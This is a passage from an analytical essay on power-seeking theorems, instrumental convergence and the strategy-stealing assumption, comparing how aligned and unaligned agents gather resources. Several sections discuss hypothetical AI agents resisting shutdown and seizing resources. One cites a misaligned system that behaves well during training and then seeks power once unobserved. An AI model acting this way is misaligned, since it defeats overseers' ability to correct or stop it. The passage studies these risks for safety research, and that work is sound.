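Khan and Piazza study a forest owner who benefits from the timber cut in each period and must leave the forest in a specified condition at the end. They assume that a single cutting age gives the most timber per year of growth. Suppose trees yield 1, 5, 12 and 14 units of timber at ages one to four. Cutting at age three gives the most per year, 4 units, and the highest steady yield comes from a forest with a third of its land at each age from one to three. Under a further condition on how the owner values timber, the forest stays near this mix for most of a long plan, even if the owner must return it to its starting condition at the end.

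Khan and Piazza offer this as reassurance that an owner who transforms an inherited forest is not betraying future generations. It won't reassure people who want old trees standing the whole time, because the old trees would be gone for most of the plan, even though the forest would be restored at the end. An agent aligned with these people would have to value the old trees in every period, so its best forest would be different.

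Knowing each agent's best steady state may not be enough to predict its path. If an agent has several, its best path can depend on where it starts. Trélat and Zuazua also describe a system with only one best steady state in which a long plan does better if it never settles there. In their numerical example, the quantity being minimized is 52.4 for the best path near that state and 45.7 for a path that spends most of its time moving round a circle. Two agents could follow the same circle and be at different points on it at any moment.

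### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent allocates resources such as energy or machines among the regions and chooses an action in each. The allocation determines which actions are available, and the actions may use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region. The agent always chooses a strategy with the highest utility.

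Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action non-null if it produces new resources for the agent. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that includes a non-null action and returns all the resources it borrows, as solar panels do when they generate as much energy as was used to make them. A "free lunch" needs no resources to begin with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if a region offers a free lunch and the agent does not care about the region's state, at least one of the agent's best strategies takes resources there. Other best strategies may leave the region alone if the agent has no use for the resources.

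Their strongest theorem gives a condition under which every best strategy takes resources. Let u be the most value the agent can get from all other regions without resources from region i. Let V be the value it gets from those regions with a strategy that a cheap lunch in region i can supply, using only resources the strategy can spare. Let Δ be the difference in value to the agent between the best and the worst state of region i. If

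V > u + Δ

then every best strategy includes at least one non-null action in region i.

Suppose V is 14 and u is 10. An agent that calculates digits of pi does not care about the region, so Δ is 0 and the agent takes resources there. If people live in the region and the aligned agent cares about their welfare, Δ might be 100, and the theorem does not apply. The aligned agent might still take some resources there, since the residents might welcome solar panels.

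Each theorem gives a condition that a particular goal meets or fails. The theorems do not count goals, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes the work as being about strategies that tend to be useful for most possible ends. We can therefore check the two agents separately. If both meet the condition, it follows only that each takes some resources from the region. They may take different resources, by different methods and at different times.

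For example, a region might have copper under a forest, and mining the copper might destroy the timber. An agent that needs copper and one that needs timber can both meet the condition, but neither can follow the other's strategy without losing the material it needs. If an agent could take both materials without giving anything up, each agent would have a best strategy that took both, because spare resources do no harm in this model.

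Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare a powerful AI system to a strong chess program, whose next move a weaker player cannot predict even though the result is clear. They treat "acquire resources" as a large class of strategies, like all the ways to win a game, and do not claim to predict particular steps.

### Three agents in the Bit Universe

Their example, the Bit Universe, lets us calculate how much of a path agents share. Each region contains a fixed number of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and weights each region by how much a 1 is worth there.

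Suppose there are three regions with ten bits each, all set to 0, and the agent starts with no energy. People live in Home, while North and South are empty. The agent must burn one bit for every bit it sets to 1, so it can finish with at most fifteen 1s. The table shows the best strategies for two unaligned agents, which do not care about Home, and for an aligned agent, which values Home most.

| Agent | Weight of Home, North, South | Bits burned | Bits set to 1 | Total value |
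|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned, prefers North | 0, 2, 1 | 10 in Home, 5 in South | 10 in North, 5 in South | 25 |
| Unaligned, prefers South | 0, 1, 2 | 10 in Home, 5 in North | 5 in North, 10 in South | 25 |
| Aligned | 2, 1, 1 | 15 across North and South | 10 in Home, 5 across North and South | 25 |

Each agent makes 30 changes. The two unaligned agents can share the first 20 by burning all of Home and using the energy to set five bits in North and five in South. After that, each burns the five bits that the other wants set to 1. They lose nothing by sharing the first 20 changes, although they want different things.

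The aligned agent and the unaligned agent that prefers North can share at most ten changes, by burning five bits in South to set five in North. After that, every change by one would lower the value the other could reach. If the aligned agent copied the burning of Home, it would lose 10 of its 25 units of value, because it values the region that the unaligned agents use for fuel. Someone who looked only at the unaligned agents' weights could easily miss this and conclude that agents with different goals follow nearly the same path of accumulation.

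Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that behaviour in the Bit Universe "may depend sensitively" on the weights and the initial state once the agent cares about the region in question. A commenter on *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, a blog post about their paper, asks how sensitive the result is to changes in the model, but still expects instrumental convergence in a wide class of models. That may be right in general. The three agents in the table each burn fifteen bits, so they acquire the same amount of energy, but not from the same places.

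The model also assumes that the agent can find the best strategy and that the value of one region does not depend on the state of another. It covers other agents only if the first agent can predict how they will respond. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave competition between similarly powerful agents to future work.

### Telling which model a case resembles

Whether two real agents are more like Radner's planners or the agents in the Bit Universe depends on the answers to these questions:

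- Does either agent value anything before the end? If neither does, Radner's theorem may apply. If either would give up some final stock for better conditions along the way, compare the steady states they prefer, since their final aims may be a poor guide.
- Will both agents use the same methods? List the methods in the fastest mix and remove any that one agent refuses. If none has to go, the refusals do not separate them. If one does, work out the fastest mix of those that remain and compare the two.
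- Is there only one fastest mix? If several are equally fast, the agents may hold different stocks throughout the plan, but an aligned agent can choose the mix people prefer without falling behind.
- Do both agents always want more? An agent that wants a fixed amount may stop long before its rival does.
- How much growth is possible before the agents have to commit themselves? A decade is a long plan if stocks double every few months and a short one if they double every twenty years.
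- How late can the agents convert what they have? The planners in the example economy could choose their final mix in the last period. If a power station takes ten periods to build, an agent that wants more of them has to start at least ten periods before the end.
- Where do the resources come from? If one agent cares about the place and the other does not, compare what each would gain from the resources with what it would lose by disturbing the place.
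- Can both agents take the resources they need? Radner's planners each have an economy to themselves. If one agent's purchases leave too few computers for the other, the second may be unable to follow the path even if it would be best for both.

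## Deciding whether the theorems apply to the two agents in question

Checking two agents for a shared path requires knowing what each of them wants. If we don't know this and predict that each agent will probably do what most goals favour, we are treating its goal as a random draw from the goals that the theorems count. That may be reasonable for an unaligned agent but unreasonable for an aligned one, so we have to consider each agent separately.

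### A shutdown-seeking agent and its permuted versions

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. His example uses the eight-state environment of Turner and colleagues, with the terminal state standing for shutdown. The agent values shutdown at 3, the upper and lower states on the left at 2 each, the upper and lower states on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, the agent goes right, and if we swap it with one of the 2s, the agent goes left.

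Thorstad says that most permutations avoid shutdown, and a full count for agents that maximise average reward confirms it. Of the orbit's 1,680 members, 1,210 strictly favour going left or right, 321 strictly favour shutdown, and 149 are tied. Thorstad's agent is among the 19 percent that strictly favour shutdown, and anyone who knows its eight values can see this without the count.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes two ways to read a claim about most permutations. On the internal reading, the claim is about how a given agent will behave. But if the agent is unsure what is rewarding, its expected values already reflect that, so the permutations add nothing. On the external reading, the claim is that the agent could easily have ended up with permuted values if its designers or training had been slightly different. Thorstad thinks this needs an argument,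 and he gives the example of his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Some people may have the opposite values, but he doesn't think he could easily have been one of them. Adding the options of blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

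The external reading is the relevant one when nobody knows an agent's goal. It has no bearing on an agent we have already described as aligned, because that agent has its goal and will act on it, even if it got the goal by luck.

### Majorities as a starting estimate

Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They claim that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking wherever the conditions of their theorems hold. They add that designers may find it hard to pick members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. Their examples of people who lack prior information are someone who knows the environment in which a system will run but not the extra rewards its developers used to guide learning or encourage exploration, and someone reasoning about future systems whose details are unknown.

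In such cases, a majority can serve as a starting estimate, which we then revise as evidence comes in. Suppose 500 goals lead an agent to resist shutdown for every one that leads it to accept, and we start by treating all these goals as equally likely. The agent then passes a test that accepting agents always pass and resisting agents pass one time in a hundred. The odds of resistance fall from 500:1 to 5:1, so resistance is still 83 percent likely. If resisting agents passed only one time in ten thousand, the probability would be about 5 percent.

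Learning that an agent is aligned is much stronger evidence about its behavior than a test result. An aligned agent accepts shutdown if the people it serves want it to, however likely resistance seemed beforehand. Learning that an agent is unaligned may rule out very few goals, which leaves the odds of resistance almost unchanged. What is true of most goals can therefore be a reasonable first guess about the unaligned agent but a poor one about the aligned agent.

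Thorstad also disagrees with Turner and colleagues about whether having more bad options makes a bad goal more likely. The answer depends on how designers fail to specify the goal they intend. Suppose they want an agent to value shutdown above every alternative. In one model, they fail 5 percent of the time, and a failure gives the agent a random goal that values a single outcome. The agent then resists shutdown 3.75 percent of the time if there are three alternatives and 4.99 percent of the time if there are 500. In another model, each alternative has an independent 1 percent chance of mistakenly being valued above shutdown. The probability of resistance is then 3 percent with three alternatives and 99.3 percent with 500.

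Thorstad's remark about crimes fits the first model, since someone who understands why robbery is wrong will usually see why blackmail is wrong too. Turner and colleagues' worry fits the second, where designers have to get each outcome right separately. An agent that learns general concepts should be closer to the first model, although a single mistaken concept could then affect many outcomes.

Thorstad makes a similar point about the Bit Universe, a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares that takes as an input how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live. Designers would naturally make that weight large, and the agent would then move resources into the region instead of out of it. This describes the aligned agent, but it doesn't help predict a rival whose designers got the weight wrong.

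### Adding harmless states

Thorstad's Dreamland case changes the number of states without making any state more valuable. It replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states that the agent can never leave, but within which it can go from any state to any other in one step. The states could stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or on the right. The same theorem that implied that staying out of shutdown was optimal for most goals then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most goals.

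Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could prevent dangerous behaviour by telling them about it. If agents would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is a poor guide. He is quite sympathetic to the second answer, and thinks accepting it means giving up most of the theorems' results.

In the house with the closet, library, kitchen and workshop, the closet stands for shutdown. Here a dormitory of 97 beds, each an end state, replaces it. The table gives the share of goals that favour the corridor, counting only goals that value a single kind of outcome. The rows differ in what the goals can distinguish.

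| What goals can distinguish | Share with one closet | Share with 97 beds |
|---|---|---|
| Every end state | 3/4 | 3/100 |
| The kind of room | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Whether the agent is asleep | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the beds reduce the share of goals that favour the corridor from a large majority to a tiny minority. But an agent that wants the library still takes the corridor, and one that wants to sleep still doesn't. Two particular agents change their behaviour only if one of them cares which bed it gets.

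The second row suggests a reply to Thorstad. Someone who accepts that agents value similar states similarly can count kinds of state instead of single states, and most goals still favor the corridor. The theorems can then still be useful, but someone has to decide which differences between states an agent's goal can depend on. That decision can change the result, because with the coarser description in the last row, goals split evenly.

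### Goals defined over features

Turner has since analysed goals of this kind. He points out that designers reward features they can observe, such as the dots Pac-Man eats or the touchdowns a football program scores, rather than choosing a separate reward for each of a trillion states. In the simplest case, a state's reward is a weighted sum of its feature values. Permuting the rewards of individual states would usually produce a goal that nobody would specify. The theorems still apply if we permute the weights instead, provided that this turns every plausible goal favouring the smaller set of options into another plausible goal favouring the larger one.

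The theorems can guarantee a larger majority when goals depend only on certain features of states. In one of Turner's examples, they guarantee only that half of all goals over states favour going right. If the goals depend only on the shape drawn on each state, with one shape available on the left and two on the right, the guarantee rises to two thirds.

The symmetry fails in another of his examples. Suppose an agent runs a data centre, and its goal depends on the change in the number of computers and the change in electricity use. It can expand, adding a computer that it may leave off or switch on, or contract, removing a computer with or without cutting electricity use. In units of one computer and the electricity it needs, expansion offers (1, 0) and (1, 1), while contraction offers (−1, 0) and (−1, −1). An agent that gives both changes a weight of −1 contracts. Swapping two equal weights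 changes nothing, so this goal has no partner that favours expansion. The theorems therefore do not apply, and whether an agent expands depends on whether it likes or dislikes having more computers and using more electricity.

Turner also considers the strategy game StarCraft II, with agents trained on a weighted sum of the resources they hold at the end. If any weight is positive, they learn to gather as much of that resource as possible. If all the weights are negative, they learn to get rid of what they have and seek no real power. A reader replied that an agent starting with a large stock might attack its opponent first, so that it couldn't interfere while the agent spent the stock. Turner answered that in the normal game, building a unit or two uses up the starting resources. The reader's point could still matter in a contest between two well-supplied agents, because even an agent whose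 goal puts no value on resources may have a reason to control its rival.

Goals that depend on the agent's own actions weaken the majority further. Suppose an agent makes three presses, choosing between two buttons each time. On the first press, one of the buttons shuts it down, after which it can still press buttons but nothing happens. Four of the eight possible sequences of presses begin with shutdown, so if the agent's goal gives each sequence an independent random value, shutdown is the best first press half the time. If the goal instead depends only on what the agent sees, and each press by a running agent leads to a different observation, there are four possible histories with survival and one with shutdown, so survival is best four times in five.

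An aligned agent that accepts limits on its means cares about its actions as well as their results. Its goal therefore belongs to the larger pool, which is evenly split between goals that favour survival and goals that don't. That pool also includes goals that ignore actions, and most of these favour survival. An unaligned agent that cares only about results may have one of these goals, so different counts can apply to the two agents even in the same environment.

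### Goals compatible with training

Training also narrows the pool of goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the remaining goals the "training-compatible goal set". A reward function belongs to this set if the trained agent's action is optimal under that function in every state the agent visited during training. The set includes goals the designers did not intend, as long as they lead to the same actions on the training data.

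One example is the video game CoinRun, in which developers train an agent to reach a coin always placed at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end are both compatible with this training. When testers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent ignores it and runs to the end.

For their theorem, Krakovna and Kramar imagine a trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else. They assume it can't return to any state it saw in training. Its training-compatible goals can then assign any nonnegative rewards to the states it can still reach, because changing those rewards doesn't affect what the agent would have done in training.

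The proof again matches goals in pairs. Suppose a goal makes shutdown the best choice. The agent collects the shutdown reward once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states many times by staying in them or returning to them. If γ is high enough, the discounted number of visits to such a state is greater than one. Swapping that state's reward with the shutdown reward then gives a training-compatible goal under which the agent avoids shutdown. If n states meet this condition, Turner and Tadepalli's n-to-1 result applies, and the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of the goals, ignoring ties.

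The farther away these states are, the higher γ has to be. If the agent can enter a room in one step and stay, any γ above 0 is enough. If the room is two steps away, γ must be above 0.5, and if it is ten steps away, above about 0.82. So more rooms count towards n for a more patient agent.

It also matters whether an agent collects the shutdown reward once or for ever. In the models of Turner and colleagues, an agent goes on collecting the reward of a terminal state for ever. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95, and an agent values shutdown at 1, a neighbouring room at 0.1 and everything else at 0. The agent shuts down if it collects the shutdown reward for ever, but if it collects that reward only once, staying in the room gives it twice as much total discounted reward, so it stays on. When the shutdown reward is collected only once, an aligned agent therefore needs that reward to be very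 large if it is to accept shutdown when asked.

The result can reverse if rewards are negative, a case that Krakovna and Kramar rule out. Suppose every state has a reward between −2 and −1, as it might if designers penalized the agent for each step to make it finish quickly. Shutting down gives a total reward of at least −2, while staying on gives at most −1 at every step, so shutdown is best for every goal when γ is above 0.5.

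Krakovna and Kramar list the nonnegative rewards among six simplifying assumptions they hope future work will relax. The other five are that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, that there are finitely many states and actions, that γ is high, and that no training state is reachable from the new one.

For two particular agents, the most important assumption is that their goals are chosen at random, and it fits CoinRun poorly. Krakovna and Kramar describe two types of goal in CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end, and both can be stated in terms of simple features. The theorem also counts goals that reward arbitrary places the agent has never seen.

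Turner objected to the same assumption, citing an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still tended to go to that corner and looked for cheese more actively once there. Most training-compatible goals would not have sent it there, so choosing one of those goals at random is a poor way to predict this behaviour. Defenders of the result agree that the training-compatible set does not predict where an agent will go, but say it can still predict that the agent will avoid shutdown.

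Turner also doubts that training gives a network a reward function to maximise. He thinks rewards strengthen some of the computations that produce the network's behaviour, and he now considers the original theorems correct but practically irrelevant to alignment. Others reply that an agent can act as if it were maximising a reward function even if nothing inside it computes one. Acting this way is enough to use the theorem, but it doesn't show that training picks the function at random.

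### A shared training history

Suppose an aligned and an unaligned agent come from the same training, and their goals both belong to the compatible set. Except where actions tie for best, the agents take the same action in every training state, so their shared prefix may be as long as the training. We can infer nothing from this about what they will do in a new situation.

If we treat both goals as random draws from the set, the result is like the earlier case of many rooms behind one door. Suppose γ is 0.9, and from the new state an agent can either shut down or move to any of nine neighbouring rooms and stay there. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, each agent chooses shutdown only about once in ten billion cases, so both almost certainly stay on. They choose the same room one time in nine. But if the people the aligned agent serves have asked it to shut down, the two agents act differently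 at the first new step, despite their identical records.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes another reason why agents might behave alike in training. A misaligned system would do what its supervisors prefer as long as it expected them to penalise anything else. Once it recognised that training was over, it would seek power more directly, possibly by new strategies. It would pass the shutdown test above almost as reliably as an aligned system, so passing would be only weak evidence that a system is aligned. The two would also stop behaving alike when the misaligned system expected to gain most from acting differently.

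A shared history could produce lasting overlap if training leaves two agents with similar goals. Thorstad points out that an agent that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, strictly speaking. We can work out how much such a difference costs. Suppose two agents maximise average reward, and their reward functions R and R′ never differ by more than δ in any state. Let a be the end state that the aligned agent likes best and b the one that its rival likes best. If the aligned agent follows its rival to b, it loses

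R(a) − R(b) ≤ [R′(a) + δ] − [R′(b) − δ] ≤ 2δ

because the rival values b at least as highly as a. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a δ of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02 per step, however early the agents' own paths would have separated.

This guarantee holds only if the two goals are close in every state either agent might choose, including new ones, and agreement in training does not ensure that. In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, two goals compatible with training can differ by the whole range of rewards in an unseen state.

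In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a more specific way for a goal to go wrong. They observe that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what people believe will help them get it. For example, a developer might reward an agent for acquiring computers because computers would help cure diseases. One agent might learn to want the cures, and another to want the computers. If no patients benefit until a late stage, both may buy computers in the same way for years and behave differently only when it is time to use them for research. Their behavior would differ sooner if patients could benefit earlier.

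### Limits on means

An aligned agent may refuse some of its rival's steps even where most goals favour them. Suppose each step an unaligned agent takes has an independent 5 percent chance of being something the aligned agent won't do. On average, the two share 19 steps before the first refusal, and they share the first 50 only 8 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance per step, they share 99 steps on average, and share the first 50 about 61 percent of the time. A refusal need not set the aligned agent back much, since an agent that won't steal a computer may be able to buy one.

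Where the paths separate depends partly on how strict the limits are. Thorstad suggests that designers could have an agent estimate the probability m that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic. The agent could then multiply the act's value by m or m², or ignore every act for which m is below some threshold. Suppose seizing a data centre is worth 14 and m is 0.75, while buying one is worth 10 and m is 0.99. An agent without limits seizes the data centre, and so does one that multiplies by m, because 10.5 is more than 9.9. An agent that multiplies by m² buys one, because seizing is then worth 7.9 and buying 9.8. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 also buys one, because it ignores the option of seizing. The weakest limit therefore keeps the aligned agent on its rival's path, but only because the agent takes an action with an estimated 25% chance of being judged morally catastrophic.

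### Experiments on trained agents

The CoinRun and maze experiments put trained agents in changed environments. So did another experiment Thorstad cites, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful. These results show that an agent can competently pursue an unintended goal in a new setting, but not how closely it follows the path of an agent with the intended goal.

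Thorstad considers such agents too simple to tell us much about more capable systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a model can recognise limits its instructions leave out. But the model only answered a question about a single act, so we can't tell from this test what it would do over a long series of steps with real resources.

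To test the shared-path claim, an experimenter would have to keep the system, the starting resources and the environment fixed and change only the goal. The experimenter would need to record every step and find where the paths separate, because two agents can resist shutdown and acquire computers equally often while taking different routes. Running each version many times would also help, since two runs with the same goal can diverge by chance. To measure imitation loss, the experimenter could let the unaligned version take the first k steps, have the aligned version continue from there, and compare the final result with what the aligned version achieves when it acts from the start.

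## Judging how much overlap strategy-stealing needs

The strategy-stealing assumption requires only that people can gain about as much flexible influence as an unaligned rival of the same size, and they might do so by taking different steps. An experiment that recorded every step two agents took would therefore show where their paths separate, but not whether people could keep up with such a rival.

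### The argument from 99 groups

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. He hopes that at least 99 percent of the universe's resources would then, in expectation, go to things people like. To see why, suppose the humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, all 100 parties are in the same position, so each should expect the same share, and humans should expect 99 of the 100 shares.

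Christiano takes this argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, each player chooses an action, and the rules of the game divide one unit of value among the players. The division may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares. Taylor considers a coalition that contains at least (k−1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and that knows how everyone else chooses. She proves that it has a policy with an expected share of at least

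(k−1)/k

whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

The proof follows the same steps as the informal argument. The coalition forms k−1 groups, each as large as the opposing side. Each group chooses its actions at random with the same probabilities as the opponents, independently of the other groups. By symmetry, the opponents' expected share is no larger than any one group's, so it is at most 1/k of the total. If the coalition has 99 of 100 players, k is 100 and the opponents' expected share is at most 1 percent.

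Smaller coalitions have no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, each player picks a number from 1 to k, and those who pick the number most players picked divide everything. A majority can secretly agree on a random number, which an outsider has only a one in k chance of guessing. Christiano similarly argues that working mainly with people who share one's values is a good strategy for a majority, but a minority that copies it will find fewer partners.

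Even in Taylor's proof, the groups can act differently from the rival. Suppose the rival picks one of three energy technologies at random and invests everything in it. Each human group then makes its own random choice among the three, so each has only a one-in-three chance of picking the rival's technology. Matching the rival's way of choosing is enough to give each group the same expected share.

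Taylor points out that the theorem is hard to apply to the real world because the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location. An agent in a desert cannot copy a plan to build a dam. She therefore suggests reading an "action" in the model as a method for turning an agent's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. But she says it isn't obvious how to infer another agent's method from its behaviour.

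Christiano says he has no clean argument for the assumption outside such models. He finds it most plausible for gathering resources, since an aligned AI could do exactly what an unaligned one does and put the money in a different bank account. He is less sure about strategies that work through particular institutions. For example, a parliament's obscure rules might allow manoeuvres that advance one set of values and have no equivalent for another. He treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is a failure of alignment. If every smart AI wanted paperclips, building a smart AI would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

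### From a plan for one goal to flexible influence

The power-seeking theorems seem most relevant to a question that Wei Dai raised in the comments on Christiano's post. Christiano had explained that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure its rival had used to find its strategy, rather than watch the rival and copy it. Dai replied that the rival's procedure searches for the best way to achieve a specific long-term goal. An aligned AI that leaves long-term goals to its users has no such goal to put into the procedure, so it cannot literally use it.

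Christiano answered that the assumption is meant to cover turning a plan that would do a lot to shape the distant future into a plan for gaining influence whose use is decided later. Dai asked whether the aligned AI would first plan for the rival's goal and then translate the result, or would look for flexible influence directly. Christiano said it would look for flexible influence directly. He added that even if the AI understood nothing about its user, it should at least find a strategy that helps with a variety of long-term goals.

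This fallback resembles the options in Turner and colleagues' theorems that are best for most goals. Such an option is a natural choice for an AI that doesn't know its user's goal. But the theorems compare the options open to one agent, not the influence gained by a flexible plan and by a plan made for a single goal. A flexible plan can be best for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal and still gain influence more slowly than the plan of a rival that already knows its own.

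The theorems also differ from strategy-stealing in what they translate. Their proofs match an agent with one that has a permuted goal, so the goal changes along with the best course of action. In strategy-stealing, the aligned agent keeps its goal and can change only the rival's plan. If the permutation swaps a forest with a quarry, an agent that wants the quarry is matched with one that wants the forest. This does not help an aligned agent that wants the forest and whose rival plans to dig it up.

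Dai also asked what would happen if the user failed to see that some resource was valuable, such as a strategic location or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano replied that if the user expects other agents' resources to be more useful than those of the user's own AI, the user would think the AI could do better by gathering what the others gather. Dai thought this might be impossible in practice, and compared it to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that the program is gaining better positions and still be unable to stop it, except by letting another program that plays directly to win choose every move.

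If people hand over every decision, they lose the ability to correct their AI along the way, and Dai sees a basic tension between keeping that ability and competing successfully. Christiano thinks people's preferences about the near future can include "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", and that an AI can serve this preference without being given a final goal. He thinks the AI can then plan as well as its rival while its users remain in control. Dai and Christiano disagree about whether people can supervise plans that they could not have made and may not understand, and no theorem about most goals bears on that.

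Dai also suggested that the unaligned AI might get things only it needs by using up things people need. An aligned AI that copied this would leave people with the wrong resources once they had worked out what they wanted. He set this objection aside because Christiano expects people to move to a better approach before anyone has used most of the universe's resources. That is a good answer for iron and sunlight, which exist in enormous quantities elsewhere, but a weaker one for a particular valley or an endangered species, which could be gone long before then.

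Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, says a single AI has the strategy-stealing property if it is equally good at optimising all the things people might want it to optimise. An AI may lack this property even when it has no unaligned rival. Suppose a system is very good at raising a country's measured output but poor at improving trust between its citizens, and people care about both. The future will then reflect the values that are easy to specify more than the others, and will drift away from what people want overall.

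Hubinger's property also doesn't require a shared path, since an AI that works towards higher output and one that works towards greater trust can be equally effective with no steps in common. Critics asked why people could not tell the AI to hold back on the values it understands until it has worked out the rest. They also doubted that skill at optimising can be separated from the goal, or that it makes sense to call an optimiser neutral between values without specifying its environment. In a world with plenty of financial data but little on friendship, a system will be better at making money, however neutral its design.

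### Overlap without influence

The examples in this part are original and need only simple arithmetic. They show why measuring the overlap between two paths, or proving that it is large, cannot establish strategy-stealing.

The rival that wants digits of pi may buy general-purpose computers for years, then replace them all with chips that can only calculate pi. If an aligned agent copied every purchase, the two paths would overlap completely, but the aligned agent would end up with chips that are useless to the people it serves. If it stopped copying just before the final purchase, it would keep its general-purpose computers and most of its influence.

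A small difference at every step can also matter more than a large one at the end. Suppose two agents start with equal stocks, and each doubles whatever it reinvests in a period. The unaligned agent reinvests everything. The aligned agent first diverts 5 percent of its stock to something people care about, such as compensating those its projects displace. After t periods, the aligned agent's stock as a fraction of its rival's is

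0.95ᵗ

which is about 0.36 after 20 periods. An observer who recorded only what the agents bought would see the same twenty rounds of purchases, 5 percent smaller relative to the agent's stock in one case than in the other. Yet the aligned agent ends with little more than a third of its rival's stock.

A single diversion of 5 percent would have left it with 95 percent. In Christiano's example, humans start with a 99 percent share. The table shows how recurring and single diversions would change that share if all the humans diverted the same fraction and the unaligned AI diverted nothing.

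| Periods of growth | 5% diverted every period | 1% diverted every period | 5% diverted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.3% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 88.4% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 37.0% | 97.3% | 98.9% |

With 5 percent diverted every period, the two sides reach equality after about 90 periods. That is a lot of doublings. A kilogram of equipment that doubled 100 times would weigh more than half as much as the sun. The disadvantage stops compounding when growth stops, so the number of doublings remaining matters as much as the share diverted each period.

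To keep at least a fraction s of what it would have had without diversions, an agent that grows for T periods can divert at most

1 − s^(1/T)

of its stock in each period. To keep 90 percent, it can afford about 0.53 percent per period over 20 periods and about 0.1 percent over 100. These figures say nothing about the direction of the agents' paths. An aligned agent could use entirely different methods from its rival's and remain within the limit, or copy nearly everything and exceed it.

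The size of the diversion depends on why an aligned agent would accept it. In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden groups the possible ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and two of these groups would produce such a diversion. In the first, some goals make it easier to gather influence, because people can more easily build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check, or coordinate around simple goals. In the second, people want more than long-term influence, since they also want to stay alive and keep their sanity while in touch with the rest of the world.

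If people use some resources on these wants now and then compete on equal terms, the loss belongs in the last column of the table. If they have to keep using resources this way, it belongs in one of the other columns. Christiano argued that people caring less about the long term might give unaligned systems a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai objected that a one-time loss could still forfeit much of the universe's potential value, and that Christiano's argument might not apply to human values that change over time.

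Limits on the methods an aligned AI will use can also put it at a disadvantage. Dai suggested that the fastest way to gain resources might involve creating many suffering minds inside computers, or that a rival might choose such a method because an aligned AI would refuse to copy it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure this was possible. If the next best method were one percent slower in each period, humans who began with 99 percent of resources would still have more than 97 percent after 100 periods. A 5 percent difference in a single period would matter less.

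### Influence without overlap

Two agents can gain equal influence without visiting any of the same states. Imagine two regions, East and West, with the same climate, sunlight and amount of copper. The unaligned agent starts in East and the aligned agent in West, and each doubles its stock every period without leaving its region. They share no prefix, and the distance between their visit distributions is 1, the maximum, but their stocks are equal in every period.

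If we recorded only how much copper and how many solar panels each agent has, the two paths would be identical. Whether this coarser description is fair depends on what the agents and their users care about. It is fair if neither region contains anything of special value, because then it makes no difference which region is which. But if people live in West and nobody lives in East, the aligned agent may have to build around their homes, and the description leaves out that difference between the regions.

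Taylor's caveat about circumstances requires this kind of translation. The aligned agent has to recognize "mine the copper in East" as a case of "mine the copper nearest to you", which an agent in either region can do. The translation is harder where the resources differ in kind. If West had wind instead of sunlight, the aligned agent would need turbines, and might gain as much influence as its rival through a quite different series of purchases.

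Imitation loss, the value an agent loses by following another's path before pursuing its own goal, is also a poor guide here. An aligned agent that followed its rival into East might find half the copper gone and lose a lot of value. That would be a reason not to copy the path, but it wouldn't be evidence against the strategy-stealing assumption, because the agent could do equally well by staying where it was. A large loss is evidence against the assumption only if no other path would do as well. A small loss is evidence for it only if following the path leaves the agent with flexible influence. The turnpike paths of the earlier economic models can supply that evidence, but an aligned agent does not need a path that its rival also uses.

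### Two agents in one world

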